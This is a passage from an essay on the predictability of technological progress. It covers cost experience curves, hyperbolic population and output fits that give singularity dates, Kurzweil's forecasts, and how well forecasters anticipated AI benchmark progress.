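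Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with Deutsch's claim that nobody can give the probability of an outcome when new knowledge will significantly affect it. Making transistors and polyester cheaper took many new ideas. The hindcasts used no information about those ideas, yet the outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should have. Deutsch could rightly reply that a fitted curve is not an explanation, since the model gives no reason why solar modules became cheap and nuclear power did not.

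A hindcast is also easier than a real forecast, because the researcher can adjust the method after seeing how it performs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that renewable energy costs have so far typically stayed within the 95 per cent ranges of real forecasts made with this method. This result is encouraging, but it covers only a few related technologies over a short period, and ranges that were much too wide would pass the same test.

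### Time or experience?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) ran the same kind of test on Wright's law, with 51 of the 53 technologies. Forecasting with Wright's law requires knowing future production, and the test used the true figures, which nobody could have had at the time. Even with this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's.

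The economist Devendra Sahal had worked out in 1979 why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, a cost that follows Wright's law also falls steadily with time, and

μ = ω × *r*

For solar modules *r* is 0.318, and −0.38 × 0.318 is −0.121, the same as the drift Lafond and colleagues measured directly from prices. Production of most of the technologies in their data grew roughly exponentially. Cumulative production grew even more smoothly, because one bad year makes little difference to a running total. Telling the laws apart would require technologies whose production had risen and fallen sharply.

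It is also unclear whether making more of something lowers its price or a lower price leads people to buy more of it. The Second World War helps separate the two effects, because governments ordered weapons to win the war, regardless of price. Our World in Data concludes that experience drove prices down, citing a study in which prices fell as weapons production grew and then fell more slowly after the war. Baumgärtner and Farmer draw a more cautious conclusion from the same study. They accept that higher demand lowered prices, but point out that a simple exponential trend had roughly the same predictive power as Wright's law.

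The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law will matter more once production growth slows. At present growth rates, solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if Moore's law holds, and $12 to $15 if Wright's law does. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

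Predicting a date with Wright's law also requires a forecast of how quickly people will adopt the technology. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for forecasting adoption on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead with adoption at only 5 per cent.

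The median forecast is that solar power will supply about 85 petawatt-hours in 2050, about as much useful energy as the world consumes today. But the 90 per cent prediction interval runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, so its upper end is 16 times its lower end.

### Why faster technologies have shorter horizons

Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also noisier. The best straight line through Farmer and Lafond's estimates is

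*K* = 0.02 − 0.76μ

with an R² of 0.87, meaning that the line accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in *K*. (Since μ is negative, faster improvement makes *K* larger.) They knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement magnifies fluctuations.

With this relationship and the error formula, one can calculate prediction horizons for a slow technology and a fast one. Suppose the forecaster has 20 past yearly changes, and that the horizon ends when the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) reaches a factor of two. At that distance, about seven forecasts in ten should still be within a factor of two of the true cost. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so one has to find the τ for which

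*K*² × (19/17) × (τ + τ²/20) = 0.693²

| | Slower technology | Faster technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift, μ | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Average noise for that drift, *K* | 0.096 | 0.40 |
| Horizon, τ | about 22 years | about 2.4 years |
| Expected fall in cost by then | about ninefold | about threefold |
| The same fall as a logarithm | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The faster technology's horizon is one-ninth as long as the slower one's in years, but more than half as long when measured by the amount of progress it covers, using the logarithm of cost. Most of the difference in years arises because the faster technology makes five times as much progress in a year. Both technologies follow the same law, and neither has reached a point where the law breaks down. This matters for a later section, which considers whether a shrinking horizon could be a sign of a singularity.

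The 22-year horizon is slightly longer than the 20 years that Farmer and Lafond tested, and the calculation ignores the correlation between neighbouring years. Their correction for this correlation shortens the horizons to about 15 years and 1.8 years. Costs then fall by a factor of a little over four over the longer horizon and about two and a half over the shorter one, so the comparison changes little.

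A more serious limitation is that the example uses the average noise for each drift, and the noise for real technologies can be far from average. Solar modules have the slower technology's drift of −0.10, but their *K* is 0.15, which cuts the horizon in the uncorrected formula from 22 years to 12. Transistors have the faster technology's drift of −0.50, but their *K* is only 0.24, which gives a horizon of nearly six years. At these drifts, the cost of transistors falls eighteenfold within their horizon, while the cost of solar modules falls only threefold within theirs. Other computer hardware is less predictable than transistors. Memory chips have a drift of −0.45 and a *K* of 0.38, close to the fitted line, so their horizon is less than three years.

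A trend is also more useful for long forecasts than for short ones. For the slower technology in the table, a forecaster who assumed no change would typically be wrong by about 15 per cent after one year, while one who extended the trend would be wrong by about 11 per cent. After ten years, the forecast of no change would be wrong by a factor of nearly three, and the trend by a factor of about one and a half. The gap widens because progress accumulates in proportion to time, while the shocks partly cancel out. This may be why a trend that looks useless to a buyer deciding whether to wait a year can be very useful to a government planning power stations.

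### Survivors and broken trends

These results come from technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. They judged this from the complete records, which someone forecasting partway through would not have had. The records came from published studies of falling costs, and many of those for chemicals came from a single 1972 book. A product that failed after three years rarely leaves a long series of prices. The 120 technologies that Wagenvoort and colleagues used had also all reached maturity, but someone looking at a new technology at 5 per cent adoption cannot be sure that it will.

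The test therefore shows how well trends continue in technologies that people keep making and improving, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology picked at random from this year's inventions. A very new technology, like the transistor in 1948, has no trend to extend. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences decided that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed less than half a pound per horsepower.

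Established trends can also change. Farmer and Lafond accept this, but reply that their data contain several clear breaks, whose effects are already included in the errors they measured. This is a good answer for breaks of the size and frequency in their sample, but not for a kind of break that none of the 53 technologies went through.

Later research suggests that some changes of pace are systematic. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covers eight energy-related technologies whose learning rates (the percentage fall in cost for each doubling of production) changed over time. *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, divides the growth of many more technologies into formative, accelerating and steady phases. The learning rate rose between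 the formative and accelerating phases in 35 of 49 cases. Chance alone would produce a rise in about half of them, so this is fairly strong evidence that the exponent in Wright's law is not constant. The yearly fall in cost, which is what matters for Moore's law, sped up between the accelerating and steady phases in only 6 of 19 cases. With so few cases, that could be chance, but it fits the evidence that costs fell more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts implied.

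The fall in a technology's total cost can slow even when the trends in its parts stay the same, if one part gets cheaper and another does not. Since the 1980s wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year, but Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen at all. Suppose that turbines and these other costs each make up half of the total at the start. The total then falls by 2 per cent in the first year. After 50 years the turbines cost about an eighth of what they did, the other costs make up nearly all of the total, and the total falls by less than half a per cent a year.

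Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power, whose installation costs have fallen as fast as its module costs, continues to get cheaper. They think bigger turbines may be harder to install, which would cancel out the savings from builders' experience. A forecaster who had looked only at the total cost of wind power would have seen a steady decline and had no reason to expect a minimum.

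### What people will do with it

Cost curves also don't predict what a technology will be used for. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which people knew that an invention worked but badly misjudged how others would use it. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser, arguing that light had never been important in communications. The first transatlantic telephone cable to use lasers and optical fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966.

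Even a perfect forecast of laser prices would not have helped the lawyers foresee the laser's use in telephone calls, because that also depended on optical fibre. In the early 1960s, fibre was too primitive to carry calls. The lawyers would have had to expect somebody to improve it enormously and then combine it with the laser.

Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use his radio for private messages to places that wires could not reach. When somebody proposed broadcasting to the public, the only regular use a future leader of the industry could think of was Sunday sermons.

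People misjudged the computer in two ways, and a trend would have helped with only one of them. Around 1949 Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, rejected the idea that there was a large market for computers. The first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes, and Rosenberg thinks Watson was not far wrong about the demand for machines like that. But Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Howard Aiken, a Harvard pioneer of computing, still thought of them as scientific instruments in 1956. He said that if a machine designed to solve differential equations also turned out to suit a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence" he had ever met. A chart of falling prices might have changed Watson's mind, but it would not have helped Aiken, who was wrong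 about what the machine could do.

Rosenberg thinks "ignorance" describes cases like these better than "uncertainty", because nobody had even a rough set of probabilities for the possible uses. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, could estimate probabilities for costs. They put the chance that solar modules would be at least as expensive in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 per cent, and could justify their method with thousands of earlier forecasts. No comparable collection of forecasts exists for uses, and it is hard to see what one would measure.

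But Rosenberg describes his evidence as anecdotal, and he was looking for failures of foresight, so it has the same weakness as the famous mistakes of Rutherford and Fermi. His cases include people who did foresee how an invention would be used. David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, imagined radio bringing news and music into every home. Some American and Japanese developers of the video recorder realised that families might want one. The Americans gave up, but the Japanese companies knew from their manufacturing experience that they could make the machine good enough and cheap enough for households. In that case, sound judgement about cost helped make it possible to foresee the use.

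## Forecasting the date of a singularity from growth curves

A falling cost curve gives a forecast for any year the forecaster chooses. Some growth curves also give a specific date, because they reach infinity at a finite time. In 1960 three researchers calculated such a date for the human population, and others have since done the same for the world economy. If one of these dates were sound, a singularity in the sense of runaway growth would be predictable, and it would be odd to define it by unpredictability.

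### How a curve reaches infinity on a date

Under exponential growth, a quantity *N* grows by the same percentage every year:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*

It doubles in a fixed time, and it is finite on every date, however far ahead. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as *N* gets larger. In the simplest case it rises in proportion to *N*, so that

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*²

Dividing both sides by *N*² shows that 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *a*, every year. Starting from a size *N*₀ at time *t*₀,

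1/*N* = 1/*N*₀ − *a*(*t* − *t*₀)

A number that falls by the same amount every year must reach zero, and *N* becomes infinite when 1/*N* gets there. This happens at the time

*t*ₛ = *t*₀ + 1/(*aN*₀)

and before then *N* = 1 ÷ (*a*(*t*ₛ − *t*)).

Suppose *t*ₛ is 100 years away. *N* doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(*t*ₛ − *t*), so a quantity that follows this law and is growing at 2 per cent a year is 50 years from *t*ₛ.

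Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any power above 1, not only 2, leads to infinity at a finite time. The growth rate only needs to rise slightly with size, provided that it never stops rising.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. In *Doomsday* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, a scientist at the University of Illinois, argued with Mora and Amiot that humans might be different because they can communicate and so cooperate against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, and its growth rate would rise with its size.

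To test this, they collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. The result was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7 per cent. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so naming a day was not serious. The fraction 0.87 does fall in mid-November, but Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

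| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | about 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion |

In 1975 the world had more people than the formula gives. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-up articles in the journal *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population fell behind it only from about 1993. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the first day of 2026. The real population was a little over 8 billion, and 13 November passed without incident.

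The growth rate showed earlier than the total that the forecast was failing. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, reports that the rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Under a simple hyperbola, growth of 2.1 per cent puts doomsday about 48 years away, and growth of 1 per cent puts it 100 years away. By that measure doomsday has been moving further away since 1968, but the total appeared to fit the forecast for another 25 years.

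The forecasts wrongly assumed that more people and better technology would keep raising the growth rate. For most of history, better farming led to larger populations. But in the last century or so, as Roodman observes, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards rose.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) stresses that von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. Their subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a population control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, though no single control mechanism caused the decline.

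A conditional forecast isn't wrong when its condition fails. But although the exact day in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" was a joke, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had some faith in the curve. They wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that technology would very probably keep up with population for at least three more generations.

### Later dates and what the infinity means

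Johansen and Sornette added the world's economic output and two centuries of share prices to the population record. They first fixed the date of the singularity at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three choices captured the acceleration of the population. When they instead estimated the date from the data, they got 2078 for population and about 2067 for American share prices. They then allowed for oscillations around the curve that speed up as the date approaches, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years. They acknowledged that an extra adjustable feature is bound to improve a fit.

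Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Output is a more natural candidate for runaway growth than population, because people can invest it in research. In one of his examples, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and all four double over a generation. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much, which triples all four inputs in the second generation and increases output ninefold.

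His model adds random shocks to this kind of growth. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the fitted model gave a median date of 2047 for the explosion, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and only a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output would never explode. Those odds assume that the model has the right form, and he found evidence that it does not. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulated histories, and the next two data points were also surprisingly high. Since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

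Yakovenko, a physicist, returned to population with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, and found that the points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. He therefore replaced the hyperbola with a curve that follows it at a distance but turns over at the critical date:

1/*N* = √((*t*ₛ − *t*)² + τ²) ÷ *C*

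Here *C* is a constant and τ is 32 years. On this curve the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. United Nations demographers expect the peak in the mid-2080s. In Yakovenko's data, the population was 8.06 billion in 2023. If it has kept growing by about 70 million people a year, it has already passed the curve's peak of 8.23 billion.

| Fit | Main data | Date | What the infinity means |
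| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 2026 ± 5.5 | What would follow if growth did not change |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output, share prices | 2052 ± 10 | An abrupt change of regime |
| Roodman | Output | 2047 ± 16 | Instability, which could bring a boom, a collapse or both |
| Yakovenko | Population | 2030 | A peak, followed by decline |

None of them expects literally infinite growth. Johansen and Sornette compare the singularity to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam, where a formula that works on one side of the change stops working on the other. They thought the slowdown after 1970 might mean the transition had already begun. Roodman agrees that a model that predicts infinity is missing something important. Inventions take time to spread, for instance, which rules out infinite output but not an enormous increase. When he added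 depletable natural resources to his model, it produced a collapse instead of explosive growth.

### Does a good fit justify the date?

All these curves fit the past well, but so do curves with quite different dates. Johansen and Sornette report that the errors of many solutions differ by only a few per cent. Yakovenko points out that when they fixed the date at three different values, they got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1 for the curves to count as simple hyperbolas. Population data up to 2000 therefore could not distinguish between singularity dates 20 years apart.

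Von Foerster and colleagues thought their extrapolation was modest because it went only 4 per cent beyond the last observation in calendar years. But on their curve, the population doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years. No amount of past growth is comparable to that, so extending a hyperbola to its end is far riskier than extending a cost trend by as many halvings as it has already been through, which is itself a considerable risk.

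The researchers of 1960 also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday with the same formula. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The errors shrank as the date got nearer. They were about a quarter of the remaining time for both Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for both Napoleon and the researchers themselves. The researchers measured these errors against their own date of 2026, which turned out to be wrong, so the exercise shows only that the fits would have agreed with one another.

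Even that agreement depends on using one curve for the whole period. Yakovenko finds that the population up to about 1700 fits a slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130. The faster curve, which reaches infinity in 2030, fits only the population after 1700. He attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise finds that the hyperbola best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era, and that a different pattern has replaced it over the last six decades. A forecaster in 1690 with perfect data and the right formula would have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than the faster curve gives, because the Industrial Revolution was not in the data.

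*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general equation. The approximation is accurate only while the population is small by the model's standard, so it fails before the date it predicts. The terms it omits are all positive, so restoring them would make the population explode sooner rather than slow its growth.

A good fit is therefore evidence that past growth made later growth faster, but it is weak evidence that this will continue until a particular year.

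### Kurzweil's 2045

Ray Kurzweil's date comes from exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, so he has to choose a level that counts as a singularity. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, chose the point at which the machine intelligence created in a year is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today, and put it in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation:

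1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. The computers made in one year will then match all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, so a year's new computers will do a billion times as much as all human brains.

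Kurzweil says that the power of information technology doubles about every year, a billionfold increase in thirty years. At that pace, step 3 would come in the early 2060s. For it to come by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months on average. Kurzweil does describe the growth of computing as doubly exponential, meaning that the doubling time itself shrinks, but the date then depends heavily on how fast it shrinks.

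AI Impacts also finds it unclear why a billion is the right number. If matching every human brain in the early 2030s would not transform the world, it is hard to see why the transformation should come at a billion times as much. The calculation covers only hardware. Kurzweil accepts that machines will need the right software and expects people to learn how to write it by studying the brain, but he does not show that this will happen on the same schedule.

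Kurzweil has offered his record as evidence. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contained predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86 per cent in total, and admitted that three were wrong. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. The volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group rated 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false.

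Much of the dispute is about wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted as examples phones in shirt pockets and music players worn as pins. He defended his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards by counting cameras and music players as computers. He also rated predictions "essentially correct" if he thought they were only a few years early, arguing that he had made them for decades, not single years. He complained, with some justification, that critics picked out the failures and ignored the rest.

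But even the graders' own totals may have been generous. One volunteer pointed out that Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would remain conventional, although his bolder prediction in the same passage, that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, had failed. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because the predictions were so specific. However, nobody measured what chance would score or how other forecasters in 1999 would have done.

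The predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, volunteers judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about the rest. Kurzweil had expected convincing virtual touch and three-dimensional phone calls to be routine. He made both sets of predictions in the same book, so comparing them gives useful evidence that his accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. Some of the failures are not independent, since several depended on virtual reality.

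Kurzweil could reply that he regards his graphs as his most important predictions. He thinks nobody can predict which project or company will succeed, but that the sum of them all is predictable, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. The last section's evidence on costs partly supports him. But his forecast for 2045 covers both the price of computing and what that much computing will do to the world, and the graders found him unreliable on what people would do with computers.

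### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes assumptions of both hyperbolic and exponential growth in the intelligence explosion that Good described. He observes that most models of the explosion use hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Even exponential growth would have to last through many doublings. Thorstad thinks such unusual claims need unusually strong evidence, and he cites von Foerster's forecast as a warning that rapid growth often slows.

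He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because research spending rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

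Defenders of runaway growth accept the fall but deny that it settles the matter. Roodman notes that output can explode even when ideas are getting harder to find, because a richer world can afford to look harder. A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research, and suppose that

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R* × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If better technology pays for more research, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*^γ, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(γ − β). Technology reaches infinity at a finite time if γ is greater than β, grows exponentially if they are equal, and slows down if γ is smaller. Thorstad's examples show that β is above zero, which everyone accepts. The open question is whether γ is larger.

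Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, thinks that for 10,000 years higher output led to more people, who had more ideas and raised output again. The demographic transition, the change to smaller families as countries grow richer, then broke the link between output and people. This would explain why growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years. AI could restore the link if machines could do the work of researchers, because more output would then buy more researchers again.

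This reply explains both the long acceleration and its end, which a bare curve does not. It also makes von Foerster's failure less damaging to forecasts about AI, since people's choice to have smaller families has no counterpart in software. But it only shows how an explosion could happen. In Moore's law, the nearest well-measured case, the extra research was roughly enough to keep growth exponential, and much of the money came from outside the chip industry's own improvements. To date an explosion, a forecaster would need to know γ and β for AI research and how long they would stay the same as machines became thousands of times more capable. Thorstad is right that fitting a curve to the past cannot provide this information.

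### Predicting when prediction will fail

Vinge estimated when superhuman intelligence would arrive and expected prediction to fail after that. These claims are consistent because people can sometimes work out where a method will fail without knowing what lies beyond that point. For example, a mathematician can tell from the terms alone that the sum 1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + … has a finite value for positive *x* below 1, but not for *x* of 1 or more. Von Foerster's simple hyperbola also fails at a known point, *t*ₛ, after which it gives a negative population.

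Kurzweil predicts a date for the singularity but also thinks we can foresee only part of what follows. He too compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, though he thinks people can still reach useful conclusions about what lies beyond it. In a later interview, which the NZ Herald republished, he said of anything vastly more powerful than the brain that "we can't anticipate what it is going to do".

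However, the date and the loss of foresight need separate arguments. A growth curve implies only that some number will become very large, and anyone with the right curve can calculate that number until the last moment. Concluding that foresight will also end requires a claim about what drives the growth, for example that it will come from minds people cannot follow. None of the four fits includes such a claim. Their dates fall within a few decades of each other, but the interpretations differ: a warning, a new regime, a boom or collapse, and a shrinking population.

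## Whether AI progress has been harder to forecast than earlier technology

Forecasts about computing have usually been more accurate than forecasts on other subjects, but many of them were about what computers would cost or whether a particular kind of system would exist. Forecasts of when machines would think have been less accurate.

### Early dates for thinking machines

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. The second prediction is harder to date. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they supplied the ideas and the machine worked through the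 cases. If the computer must both discover and prove the theorem itself, the prediction arguably came true only in the 2020s.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Sixty-two came from experts, whose dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. They found no support for the popular theory that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictors gave a date within five years of the end of their own life expectancy.

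Dates fifty years apart cannot all be right, so many of these experts must be badly wrong. But nobody could measure the errors in 2012, because most of the dates were still in the future. Armstrong and Sotala also had no matching collection of dates for fusion power or space travel, so their study can't show that AI was harder to foresee than other technologies.

They had expected poor results, because experts judge best when they soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI rarely do. They also distinguished "grind", meaning progress through money and hard work, from progress that needs a new idea. Managers predict grind fairly well. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and thought any such estimate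 would need much wider margins of error.

### Four benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, gave forecasters some of the feedback they had lacked. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June for the next four years. The entrants were professional forecasters on the site Hypermind, who were paid for accurate probabilities. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results.

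| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

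The first two results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected the MATH score to pass 50 per cent in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly bold, because the best system at the time scored 6.9 per cent. The score passed 50 per cent in less than a year. Progress was slower than forecast only on the altered images, which test reliability more than ability.

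Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecaster could claim to be, which might explain part of the failure. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose members faced no such limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Google published the record MATH result on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked much better, but the forecast for 2025 would still have been three years off.

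Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result, 69.6 per cent, came at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had also predicted where the improvements would come from and was mostly right, although he forgot that new models would train on more data. These two results suggest, though only weakly, that a year of feedback helped.

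Some people had better information than these forecasters. One entrant in the Hypermind contest commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### AI and green hydrogen in one tournament

The fairest comparison between AI and other technology comes from a tournament in which the same people forecast both. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, Tetlock's name for the most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters in an earlier tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that were settled first. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

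| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because better language models raise all these scores together. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. Instead, the four surprises may be little more than one large mistake about how fast language models would improve.

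The same groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. These numbers alone give no reason to think AI is especially hard to forecast.

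The errors may run in opposite directions because a better AI model can reach users as soon as its maker releases it, while somebody has to finance and build a hydrogen plant. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, similarly thinks that AI can improve faster than it is put to use, because driverless taxi operators have to deal with one city's regulations after another. He expected driverless cars to provide 2.2 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3 per cent.

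Over all 38 questions, the typical individual forecaster did no better than predicting no change or extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI questions. The medians of everyone's forecasts were considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. This agrees with the older studies, in which people who extended numerical trends did best.

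### METR's curve

The best-known trend in AI ability comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the hours a skilled person would need for the task. METR calls this measure the model's time horizon, which is unrelated to prediction horizons. In 2025 METR reported that models' time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

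If AI follows a curve like that, it is as forecastable as the price of transistors. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows how the same curve can raise or lower a forecast. The writer saw a reasonable case that the year's results justified more trust in extending the trend, and so a higher chance of fully automated AI research by 2033. But the writer had also thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite possible, and its absence counted at least as much in the other direction. Full automation before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that broke the trend.

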